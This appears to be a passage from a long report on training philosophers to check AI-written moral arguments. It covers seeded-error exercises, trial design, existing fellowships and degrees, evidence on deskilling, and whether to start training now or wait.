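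A course should therefore teach a few general procedures and have each student practise them on several topics, including her own. This fits Abrami and colleagues' finding about explicit principles and concrete topics. The course should also show students many kinds of failure, since Bahner and colleagues' students learned to distrust only the function that had failed. One exercise could contain an invented survey, another an invalid step in an argument, and a third a misdescription of an opponent's view.

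### Feedback without an answer key

A forecaster eventually learns whether the missile test took place, but our researcher will never get confirmation of whether it is permissible for the couple to conceive. She can therefore keep a bad reasoning habit for years without finding out. Practice without feedback may even make her more confident but no more accurate.

Seeded errors provide some feedback. A teacher who has planted a flaw can tell the student at once whether she found it, and can show her the sound version if she didn't. The student could also give a probability that each argument contains an error and receive a Brier score, as forecasters do. If half the arguments have errors and she says 90% for all of them, her average score will be 0.82, which is worse than the 0.50 she would get by always saying 50%. She would quickly learn that suspecting every argument hurts her score. But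 she learns only about errors that the teacher thought of, and if those errors resemble one another, she may learn to recognise the teacher's habits instead.

A teacher can also use questions that have since been resolved. Few moral questions have answers that everyone accepts, and students usually know those answers already, but many moral arguments contain factual predictions that can be tested. For example, an old article might claim that allowing payment for some medical donation would cause unpaid donation to collapse. If a country later allowed payment and collected data, students could estimate how likely the prediction was before learning the result. Teachers could also use articles whose authors later withdrew an argument or corrected a proof. These exercises train students to judge the factual and logical parts of an argument, but a student could become excellent at both and still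 make poor moral judgments, such as about what parents owe their children.

For those judgments, the best available comparison may be with a panel of experts who hold opposing views. The student rates how much an objection damages an argument, then sees the experts' ratings and reasons. If a consequentialist and a deontologist both give an objection 0.1 out of 1 and she gave it 0.9, she has probably misunderstood something. If their ratings are 0.2 and 0.8, she has learned that the objection is contested, and she shouldn't change her rating just to match the average. Each expert should write down a rating before seeing anyone else's.

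A panel of experts can pass on its own mistakes, and a student who wants a good mark may learn to predict their answers without understanding them. Teachers can reduce these problems by marking the student's reasons as well as her numbers, and by changing the panel's members between exercises.

### A trial that would test a course

A direct test would start with researchers and doctoral students in ethics who want to take the course. The organisers would randomly assign half of them to take it. The other half would spend the same number of hours reading and discussing the same machine-written essays, without instruction in how to check them. If the course group did better, the difference couldn't be due to practice or enthusiasm alone. A third group could receive only a one-page checklist, and if that worked as well as the course, few people would need the course.

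Everyone would take a test before the course, just after it and six months later. Each test would follow the earlier design, mixing sound arguments with arguments that contain one seeded error. A language model that the course hadn't used would write the arguments, on topics the course hadn't covered, and someone other than the teachers would insert the errors. The organisers would prepare three sets of arguments of similar difficulty and vary the order of the sets between participants, so that an unusually hard set wouldn't look like a decline in skill.

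The main result would be the difference in d′ between the groups after six months. The organisers would also report how readily each group flagged arguments, to show whether the course had merely made participants more distrustful. If the trained group's d′ rose at first and then fell back, the organisers could try a refresher session.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

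people per group = 16 ÷ (effect size)²

Suppose the course raises people's true d′ by 0.3, and true d′ varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a test with ten flawed and ten sound arguments, luck adds variation with a standard deviation of about 0.59. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.59²), or about 0.77, so the effect size is 0.3 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.39, and each group would need about 105 people. Doubling the test to 40 arguments would reduce the effect of luck, and about 75 people per group would be enough. But at five minutes an argument, each test would take more than three hours, so some participants would quit. The organisers should recruit more people than the formula requires and pay them to finish, because the weaker referees dropped out of the *BMJ* trial.

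Finding errors is only one of the supervisor's skills, so the trial should include other tasks. To test whether people can resist a persuasive argument, the organisers could ask them how likely a moral claim is to be true, give them a polished argument for it and ask again. Half would get a sound version of the argument and half would get a version with a seeded error. A good course should reduce the flawed version's influence much more than the sound version's.

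To test how well people pose questions, the organisers could give each participant a vague question, such as whether it is wrong to eat fish, and half an hour to write prompts about it. Judges who didn't know which group each participant was in would check whether the prompts defined the important terms, separated factual questions from moral ones and concealed the participant's own view. Finally, each participant would use the AI's answers to write a short essay, and philosophers who disagree about the question would grade its reasoning.

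## Programmes and fellowships

*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, describes a computer science class at Northeastern University. The students discussed whether a self-driving car should stay in its lane and kill two jaywalkers, or swerve and kill one person who is crossing legally. This is philosophy about AI, whereas a supervisor of AI work might have to read a machine's essay about the car and work out which step of its argument fails. Both tasks need careful moral reasoning, but someone could take many classes like this one without ever practising how to check a machine's argument.

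Most programmes that combine philosophy with AI teach the first task. None of the eleven described below has the second as its main purpose, though two come close.

### Programmes for trained philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, paid philosophers to work on AI from January to August 2023. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and postdocs a $60,000 grant, their student fees and help with housing. Fellows worked full-time, heard talks by philosophers such as Shelly Kagan and Hilary Greaves and by machine-learning researchers such as Rohin Shah, and wrote papers about unclear concepts in AI safety.

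The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports eighteen papers, on topics such as corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. One draft, by William D'Alessandro, asks whether an AI that follows deontological rules would be safe. D'Alessandro did this ethical inquiry himself, and the programme's description doesn't mention judging a machine's philosophy. In the comments under the announcement, Wei Dai suggested several problems for the fellows and put metaphilosophy at the top of his wish list. An organiser promised to look at them, but CAIS doesn't name metaphilosophy among the papers' topics.

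The organisers said a second round would probably depend on the results of the first. CAIS lists only the 2023 fellowship, and applications are closed. This kind of fellowship is expensive. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, although this also paid for a workshop and some competition prizes.

Northeastern runs a shorter programme for graduate students, AI + Data Ethics (AIDE) Summer. According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, the 2026 edition ran in person for nine weeks, from 1 June to 31 July. Northeastern University's *Co-Lead for Python and Machine Learning Lab*, an advertisement for a teaching job, says the programme takes about 10 to 12 philosophy students. They have 14 lab sessions on Python programming, machine learning, neural networks and large language models.

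Northeastern University's *Summer Training Program to Expand the AI and Data Ethics Research Community* describes the programme's first edition, held in 2023. Participants took a seminar on the ethics of AI, attended career workshops and did a research project with a faculty mentor. They received $12,000 for ten weeks. Applicants needed some background in philosophy and had to submit a writing sample on any topic.

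AIDE therefore chooses people who can already write philosophy and teaches them machine learning. It is probably the best short course available for the fourth of the supervisor's skills. A student who has trained a small model herself will easily see why the same prompt can produce two different verdicts. But she may never have practised on anything like the five pages about barely good lives. The programme's future depends on grants. Northeastern University has received $400,000 from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation for AIDE and a related field school, but only the 2026 edition of AIDE appears in the foundation's record of the award.

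### Part-time projects

The Future Impact Group (FIG) fellowship lets people keep working or studying while they take part. FIG's *Our Fellowship* describes 12 weeks of remote work, at 5 to 10 hours a week, on a project that an experienced researcher leads and supervises. The total is 60 to 120 hours, about as much time as each Princeton student spent on the argument-diagramming seminar.

Most of the Future Impact Group's philosophy projects for spring 2025 were about AI. For example, the philosopher Patrick Butlin wanted graduate students to read the literature on agency and moral status and write 8 to 15 pages on their findings. One project was much closer to supervising AI work. Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper hoped to make AI systems better at decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. The group said a first step might be to build a collection of critiques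 of philosophical arguments, most of them flawed on purpose. Each critique would be labelled good or bad, and an AI system would learn from the labels to tell the two apart. Applicants needed experience with language models or a good record in a difficult field of philosophy. Those who didn't know the relevant puzzles could still apply if they were willing to read for 15 hours first.

Cooper and Oesterheld's later dataset of rated critiques closely resembles this plan. The work would also be good practice for a human reader, because someone who plants a flaw has to know exactly where the argument fails. But the project leads' goal was a better AI critic, and FIG reports no test of whether the fellows became better critics themselves. The leads also warned that the project was at an extremely early stage, so the fellows may have done something else.

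FIG still accepts expressions of interest. The listings site andpurpose.world describes a round in winter 2025, with a minimum of eight hours a week.

Undergraduates and master's students can apply for ValuesLab's *Student Research Fellowship at the Intersection of AI, Values, and Philosophy*. It pays $2,500 for a semester of independent research, with a philosopher or computer scientist as mentor. The fellowship had three fellows in 2025/26 and has four in 2026/27. Only one of the seven is majoring in philosophy.

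Joy Zhang, a current fellow who studies economics and psychology, plans to test whether language models relax their moral rules when users tell them a sympathetic story. Yordanos Kassa is building an AI assistant for proofs in Lean, which has a proof checker to verify whether they are correct, whereas ethics has no equivalent.

The Better Futures Fellowship has a subject closer to ethics. According to *Applications Open*, it runs remotely from 31 August to 1 November 2026, in groups of about four to eight. Fellows spend five weeks discussing how humanity could have a flourishing long-term future, then four weeks on projects. Applicants should already have relevant experience.

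### Support for independent work

Members of Oxford's Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) work alongside colleagues instead of taking lessons. Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) reported that the Cosmos Institute funds the lab and that the philosopher Philipp Koralus directs it. The lab accepts technologists, academics and sometimes artists, based strictly on their skill, track record and fit with its mission. They stay for 90 days to a year or more, work on their own projects and join a philosophy group and an engineering studio.

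The lab doesn't pay its members or provide academic supervision or teaching. An experienced researcher could learn a great deal there from people in the other field, but a beginner would have nobody whose job was to correct her. The next deadline is 27 November 2026.

Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships* lists a fellowship with a typical award of $75,000 a year, for up to one year, but applications aren't open at present. The institute's small grants may matter more to supervisors. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* includes Fiona Gu's "The Hack Method", a pilot test of what happens when users learn to stress-test AI reasoning, and an assessment Kolento Hou is developing of whether people direct AI or defer to it. Together, the projects resemble the training and measurement halves of a trial. But the announcement has only a one-line description of each, with no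 results and no indication of whether either uses moral arguments.

In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation invited people to build AI tools for reasoning and coordination through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. The fellowship offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, from July to October, with an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts. Fellows would develop prototypes and could present them to potential funders at the end. A tool that finds unstated premises would be useful to a researcher checking AI work on ethical questions. But someone could build an excellent one and still be unable to tell whether the premises it found were the right ones.

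### Degrees and classes for students

King's College London announced a degree in AI and philosophy in *King’s launches ’first-of-its-kind’ degree in AI & Philosophy* (2024). The degree lasts three years and requires AAA at A-level. The university's *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* lists a start date of September 2027.

According to King's College London's *Teaching & Modules*, first-year students take 60 credits in AI and 60 in philosophy, or about 600 hours of work in each. The AI half includes statistics and a module on logic and knowledge representation. The philosophy half includes methodology, but students can choose epistemology over ethics and so finish the year without an ethics module. King's assesses students mainly by written examination. Examiners could easily ask students what is wrong with a machine-written argument, though King's doesn't mention doing so.

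Other universities teach philosophy to computer science students. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS, which began in 2017, puts short ethics modules into technical courses. Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) describes one on computer security, in which students discussed whether a company may booby-trap its data to destroy a hacker's machine. Demand from computer science teachers now exceeds what the programme can supply.

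*Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Harvard typically runs ethics modules in 24 courses a year and Northeastern, Stanford and Toronto have similar programmes. A module usually takes one or two class periods, which is enough to introduce a question but not to give students much practice in analysing arguments. The instructors may learn more about supervision than the students do, because philosophers who design a module have to learn the technical content of the course. Harvard has recently employed up to four full-time philosophy postdocs for this work.

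### Training inside a department

A department can also train its own staff. At a 2026 session at the University of Warwick, a philosopher gave colleagues practical advice on using AI in their research. The speaker found AI useful for searching, organising material and checking drafts, but not for writing or summarising.

One technique was to check a draft against a single source, then give the system that check as an example to repeat for every other source. This could have caught some of the misused references in the retracted medical ethics articles. The speaker also advised colleagues to give a system all the information they would need to do the task themselves.

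Such a session is cheap to organise and can use examples from the staff's own work. But the best subscriptions cost at least £720 a year, so some people may not be able to apply what they learn unless the department pays. The advice was also mainly about having AI check people's work, and supervisors need to check AI's work as well.

### The programmes and the four skills

The table shows what participants do that is relevant to each skill. A dash means the programme's description includes nothing relevant, though an individual mentor may still teach the skill.

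| Programme | Posing questions | Finding errors | Resisting persuasion | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS fellowship (2023) | Own research topics | Philosophical research | – | Guest talks |
| AIDE Summer | Own research topics | Philosophy seminar | – | 14 labs |
| FIG philosophy projects | – | Flawed critiques, in one project | – | In some projects |
| ValuesLab fellowship | Own research topic | – | – | In some projects |
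| Better Futures Fellowship | – | Group discussion | – | – |
| HAI Lab | Own project | Philosophy group | – | Engineering studio |
| Cosmos fellowship and grants | Own project | Stress-testing AI reasoning, in one pilot | Assessing deference to AI, in one project | In some projects |
| Future of Life Foundation fellowship (2025) | Own project | – | – | Building prototypes |
| King's degree | – | Logic and methodology | – | Part of the AI half |
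| Embedded ethics modules | – | Class discussion | – | In the host course |
| Warwick staff session | Giving a system enough information | Checking drafts against sources | – | Practical advice |

The entries for posing questions are weaker than they look, because choosing a research topic is only distantly related to writing a prompt that defines its terms and hides the writer's opinion. Of the eleven, only the Warwick session clearly covered what to put in a prompt.

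The column on resisting persuasion is almost empty. None of the programmes describes an exercise in which participants read a polished argument, decide whether to believe it and then learn that it contained a planted flaw. A teacher could prepare this exercise in an afternoon and add it to AIDE's labs or a methodology module at King's.

Only the FIG project and the Warwick session come close to teaching supervision. FIG fellows could practise judging philosophical critiques, but the purpose was to train a machine. The Warwick event covered AI in philosophical research, but it was a single session of practical advice.

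The field is also smaller than the table's eleven rows suggest, because some programmes share people and funders. Elliott Thornley wrote papers for the CAIS fellowship and later led a FIG project. Dan Hendrycks helped announce the fellowship and also offered FIG projects. The Cosmos Institute funds HAI Lab and gives grants to people who attended its seminar.

### Outcome data

The most detailed outcome data come from Northeastern's version of the embedded modules. In autumn 2021, Kopec and colleagues surveyed computer science students before and after modules that lasted no more than two class periods. Students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 416 students enrolled, 189 gave usable answers to both surveys.

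| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before university, I was confident that I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

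The last statement was a check, because a module can't change what a student wanted before university. Agreement with it rose anyway, by as much as agreement with the second statement and slightly more than agreement with the fourth. When the researchers compared the other changes with this rise, only those for the first and third statements remained statistically significant. The study also had no group of students who took the same courses without the modules, so something else in those courses could have caused the changes.

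On average, the students agreed that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13), but not that it had improved their programming (2.58), which suggests that they weren't just being polite. But the *BMJ* trial showed that such impressions are weak evidence. Kopec and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested more complex goals, such as ethical reasoning and forming arguments, and say they are looking for a feasible way to do so.

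Student opinion at Harvard has been less favourable. In *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, an article in the student newspaper, Lattman wrote that few students took the programme seriously.

The King's degree has no results yet, because nobody can have completed a three-year course announced in September 2024. Discover Uni's page for the degree, *BSc (Hons) Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, shows figures, but they come from students on other courses.

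### What publications and jobs measure

The fellowships mostly report what their participants went on to do. CAIS counts papers. The Future Impact Group lists blog posts, confidential policy memos and co-authored papers under consideration at leading machine-learning conferences. It also says its alumni have received offers from organisations such as OpenAI and the British government's AI policy team.

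These achievements may have little to do with the training, because the programmes select people who were likely to succeed anyway. Simon Goldstein and Elliott Thornley wrote papers for the CAIS fellowship. Goldstein later published the article that Claude mostly wrote, and Thornley co-organised the AI Philosophy Competition. Both now have unusual experience of AI-written philosophy, but they were already trained philosophers when CAIS chose them, and the fellowship wasn't about supervising AI.

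A programme's effect can be estimated by comparing its participants with the applicants it narrowly rejected. If 60% of participants publish a paper within two years, and 55% of the narrowly rejected applicants also do, the programme probably raised its participants' publication rate by only about five percentage points.

Even a fair comparison of publications wouldn't measure how well researchers recognise bad machine-written arguments. A paper can satisfy referees even if its author believed many such arguments while working on it, and a language model may have written much of the paper.

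AI companies hire philosophers, and Northeastern's Ethics Institute presents AIDE as preparation for such work. The institute cites an article from *The Economist*, *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, which describes philosophers training models in the Socratic method, which involves feigning ignorance and asking a series of questions to clarify meanings and expose contradictions. Experts reportedly find that the method makes models less eager to please.

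That work requires skill in asking questions, but its purpose is to change how a model behaves. A company could hire someone excellent at it without testing whether she can spot an equivocation in a moral argument. The article also cites American unemployment rates of 7% for people who studied computer science and 5.1% for those who studied philosophy. These rates cover people in every kind of job, so they are very weak evidence of demand from AI companies.

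A programme could measure its effect by drawing lots for places. If AIDE had 24 equally strong applicants for 12 places, it could choose 12 at random, then give all 24 the test with seeded errors at the end of the summer. Some applicants would dislike losing a place by chance, but programmes already turn away good people. HAI Lab tells applicants not to read a rejection as a judgment on the quality of their work.

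The main difficulty is sample size. By the formula in the previous section, a trial with 12 people in each group could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 1.15 or more. Even the Princeton seminar's effect on students' essays was smaller than that. AIDE would need about nine summers with groups of this size to detect the effect of 0.39 in the earlier example. Several programmes could get an answer much sooner by using the same test and combining their results, provided they all taught the skills it measured.

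## Training people now or waiting

A department that wants people who can supervise AI work in ethics could start training them this year. It could also wait until the systems or the courses improve, or until the need is clearer. One reason to wait is that training takes time people could spend on ethics itself.

### The case for waiting

Developers release new models every few months, so a course may prepare students for a system they will never use. Wei Dai gives the example of six-fingered hands in AI-generated pictures. In 2024, a teacher could have told students to spot these pictures by counting the fingers. Once models got better at drawing hands, anyone still relying on that method would have mistaken fakes for photographs.

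Old habits can also make people too suspicious. A trainee might flag 70% of flawed arguments and 30% of sound ones. If half of a system's arguments are flawed, 70% of her flags will be right. If only a tenth of a later system's arguments are flawed, then in every hundred she will flag 7 of the 10 flawed ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so only about 21% of her flags will be right. Her d′ hasn't changed, but her threshold for flagging no longer suits the system.

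Constant change is a weak reason to wait, though, because the same reason will apply next year. Many of the errors also predate computers. Aristotle wrote about arguments that rely on a word having two meanings, and someone who can notice when an argument about kidney sales shifts the meaning of "free" can do so whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Later systems may also be better teachers, and a student in 2030 might learn in a month what would take her a year now. But in ethics, an AI tutor could pass on its blind spots to the people who are supposed to catch them. Claude Opus 4 praised the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia, and a student it had taught might have made the same mistake. A department would need competent supervisors just to find out whether the tutor was good enough.

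Finally, later systems may need less supervision. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to philosophically reflective AI systems. If he is right and such systems arrive soon, someone who spends years learning to check machine-written arguments may finish just as machines become better at it than she is. But he says the systems must first be aligned (roughly, have the values people want them to have), coherent and well tested. People would have to do some of that testing, since human philosophers grade the first systems in his series of escalating stages. A defender of waiting can reply that this would take a few dozen experts and not a new profession, but that is a good reason to train fewer people, not to delay their training.

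### The case for starting now

In a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work on reducing existential risk is most valuable. One of his considerations, nearsightedness, favours later work, because people who prepare for a distant problem may prepare for the wrong one. Others favour earlier work, because an effort is easier to steer while it is small, skills remain useful after someone has learned them, and early recruits can help the effort grow. These considerations also fit courses in ethics well, though Ord wasn't discussing such courses. The last fits especially well because good teachers of argument analysis are scarce.

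The most obvious reason to start now is that expertise takes years to develop. A doctorate in philosophy often takes five or more, and few people can judge a subtle argument about procreation before they have read a lot of the debate. People who already have a doctorate have done most of this work and may need only a short course on AI, which they could take later. This reason therefore applies much more strongly to students than to established philosophers.

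A second reason to train people now is that the need could arise suddenly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a possible period in which AI speeds up technological and political change so much that people face one consequential, hard-to-reverse decision after another, including how to treat digital beings that deserve moral consideration. They argue that people can't always leave such challenges to future AI systems. If they are right, there won't be time to spend five years training a supervisor once the decisions begin.

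Training people now may be too early. Ord himself told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, and someone who trains this year might have changed careers by then. She also couldn't help in an emergency if the people making the decisions never asked her.

The case for training people now depends heavily on how likely they are to be needed before late starters are ready, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that waiting for better tutors would halve the cost of training a supervisor. If the chance of an early need is 10%, starting now is worthwhile if having her ready for it is worth more than five times the full cost of her training, since 10% of that value would then exceed the half of the cost that waiting would save. If the chance is 1%, having her ready would have to be worth more than fifty times the cost.

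The third reason is that teachers have to run a course to find out what it should teach. Nobody yet knows whether students find hidden moral premises harder to spot than invented surveys, or how many exercises they need. But a pilot with two dozen students could answer some of these questions, so this is a reason to start small. Some of the answers will be about today's AI systems and will go out of date, though what teachers learn about the students should last longer.

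### Which skills last

The argument for waiting is much stronger for some skills than for others.

| Skill | Likely to last? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing arguments | Yes | Whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on who wrote the argument |
| Knowing the literature | Mostly | Parfit's cases from the 1980s are still in use, though new work keeps appearing |
| Calibration about one's own judgment | Yes, with practice | The supervisor stays the same person when the system changes |
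| General knowledge of machine learning | Partly | Developers may change how they train models |
| Knowing how often a particular system is wrong | No | A new version has a new error rate |
| Prompting habits | Mostly not | A new system may respond differently to the same wording |
| Recognising one model's style | No | Developers can change it with the next release |

Some entries are debatable, such as knowing the literature. A supervisor needs this knowledge to notice what a text leaves out, even though a system can already recall more of the literature than any person. She can ask for Parfit's case of the woman who could wait two months only if she knows or suspects that such a case exists.

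Prompting also combines two skills. Defining "wrong" and "barely worth living" will stay useful because the question itself is ambiguous, and a human colleague would need the same definitions. Knowing that a particular model leans towards "no" is useful only until the developer replaces that model.

A simple model puts numbers on the difference. If a skill loses half its value in every period of h years, the share left after t years is:

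share left = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

The results below are for a perishable skill with an assumed half-life of six months and a lasting one with an assumed half-life of ten years.

| Time since training | Six-month half-life | Ten-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 93% |
| 2 years | 6% | 87% |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 71% |

Perishable skills can still be worth learning. Over the first year, the perishable skill provides as much value as about 0.54 years at full strength, and the lasting one about 0.97. For a researcher whose project ends in a year, an hour spent on prompting is therefore a better use of time if it is at least 1.8 times as useful to her at the start as an hour spent on the lasting skill. Over ten years, it would have to be ten times as useful.

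The smooth curve is a simplification, since a prompting trick may work perfectly until a new model appears and then suddenly fail. The curve also leaves out forgetting. Reconstructing arguments may still matter in 2036, but a person who never practises will get worse at it. The *BMJ*'s trained referees lost roughly 40% of their advantage between the second paper and the third, which suggests a half-life of less than a year. That estimate is very rough, but it means that teaching a skill once isn't enough, even if the skill stays useful.

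### Where future supervisors will come from

Philosophers acquire judgment mainly through slow work. A doctoral student reads forty articles to write one, drafts an argument, looks for objections and learns from her adviser that she missed an obvious one. Reading, drafting and looking for objections are also the tasks an AI system can most easily take over. An established researcher can delegate the search for objections and still recognise a bad one, but a student learns to recognise bad objections partly by looking for objections herself.

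Her incentives make the problem worse. If she delegates, her papers may be just as good and she may write more of them, and hiring committees see the papers. If her rivals delegate too, she may feel she'll fall behind by working slowly. The profession could end up with more publications and fewer people able to judge them. This shortage would take years to notice, because a student who starts in 2026 won't be training others until the 2030s. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the general problem the "stock-formation gap", meaning that data on how people use their existing skills don't show whether beginners are acquiring those skills.

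On the other hand, students may never have learned much from some of the work that AI systems take over. A student in a small department where nobody works on population ethics might also get better objections from an AI system than from her teachers. How much learning she loses probably depends on how she uses the system, and an experiment with programmers gives some idea of how much that could matter.

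In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a software library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67% (effect size 0.74). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

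Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant. The four who delegated everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were the slowest. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two others let the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have chosen the approaches that scored higher.

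Finding errors in code resembles finding them in arguments, and the participants, like graduate students, were trying to learn something new. But they had at most 35 minutes for the tasks and took the quiz immediately afterwards, and Anthropic acknowledges that the study doesn't show whether the gap lasts. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to fix them. A computer reports a programmer's errors, but a philosophy student who equivocates gets no such report. Working without AI may therefore teach her less than it taught the programmers, unless a teacher or fellow student reads what she wrote.

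### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have found that AI can improve learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes in subjects such as statistics, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools at once and which would wait a term. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) when the researchers analysed individual students, and by 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) when they analysed whole classes, so the true benefit could be very small.

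Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier trials in which AI harmed learning. One was a high-school mathematics trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who warned about AI "without guardrails". Two of its researchers also worked on the new trial. Li and colleagues think the results differed because the instructors knew their students, and most of them made students attempt a problem before getting an answer. But their trial was too small to compare the 33 types of tool, so they can't tell which ones worked.

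*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested Google's tutoring model on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had the model's support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The tutors praised the Socratic questions it drafted, and several said they had learned new ways to teach from it. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small, exploratory and run by the companies that built the tools.

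In all these trials, the teacher knew the right answers. An ethics teacher could safely borrow the parts that don't depend on knowing who is right in the whole debate. For example, a tutor could ask a student to state the missing premise in an argument about kidney sales, and reveal the teacher's version only after she has tried. Letting the tutor judge her objection to premise 1 would be riskier. Even the simpler task can go wrong. An instructor in Li and colleagues' study rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times and still couldn't stop it from answering the discussion questions for the students.

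### Losing a skill one already has

Established philosophers face a different danger, deskilling, which means losing a skill by relying on a machine to do it. Much of the recent debate about deskilling concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study covered only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. This fell to 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

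The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, but the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and that should have raised the rate. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and his co-authors have since called their work "hypothesis-generating".

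A later Norwegian trial found no such effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
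| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while using AI, but after they stopped they were no better or worse than before they started, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors barely changed, but their confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a substantial loss is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when they did others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so deskilling may be real but temporary.

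*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI did better later, though the study included only six doctors.

We can infer little about philosophers from any of this. Spotting a growth on a moving image depends mostly on attention, and a doctor who expects the software to mark it may look around less. A philosopher who always asks a system for objections could similarly stop looking for her own. But she can reread a paragraph as often as she needs, and understanding why an argument fails may fade more slowly than a habit of scanning. If her skill did fade, it would also be harder to notice, because nobody tracks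 the equivocations a philosopher misses the way a hospital can track the adenomas its doctors find.

### Ways to hedge

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should take their uncertainty about AI seriously and plan a portfolio of work across a group. A department could do this by training a few doctoral students now while most of its staff wait. It would then have some supervisors if they were needed early, and would have used few resources if they were never needed.

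A department could also split the training, teaching argument reconstruction and the literature in the first year of a doctorate and leaving prompting and the habits of particular models until a few weeks before students use them. This adds little work, since philosophy students need the first-year material anyway. But students may spend years using AI badly before anyone teaches them to use it well. A one-page guide to the current systems, which a teacher rewrites every term, would reduce this problem.

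Doing some work without AI protects against both deskilling and the loss of apprenticeship. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and ask hospitals to measure performance separately with and without it. Neither recommendation comes from a trial, but both are easy to copy. A student could write down three objections of her own before asking a system for more, and once a term she could analyse an argument without any help.

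A rule against using AI isn't enough, though. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second pilot about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. They were paid online workers who wanted to finish a task, and doctoral students have more reason to learn. But students also have deadlines, so a department that cares about unaided skill should test it in person, and an oral examination on an unfamiliar argument would be enough.

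If AI systems become much better than people at finding objections, a researcher who insists on finding her own will write worse papers more slowly. A few hours of unaided practice a month may be a reasonable compromise until someone measures how much practice the skill needs.

The last hedge is for teachers to repeat the seeded-error test whenever a major new model appears, using arguments that the model wrote. If people who took the course no longer do better than people who didn't, the course needs changing. Teachers should also have specialists look for errors in a sample of the model's arguments where none were planted. If the specialists find far fewer errors than before, supervisors can be less suspicious and perhaps check only the arguments that matter most.

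A department should decide in advance what result would justify less supervision of AI systems. Otherwise, people who are tired of checking may treat any improvement as good enough. Specialists also need enough skill to find the errors that remain, so if the department stops training people because the systems look reliable, it may later have nobody who can tell whether the systems are still reliable.
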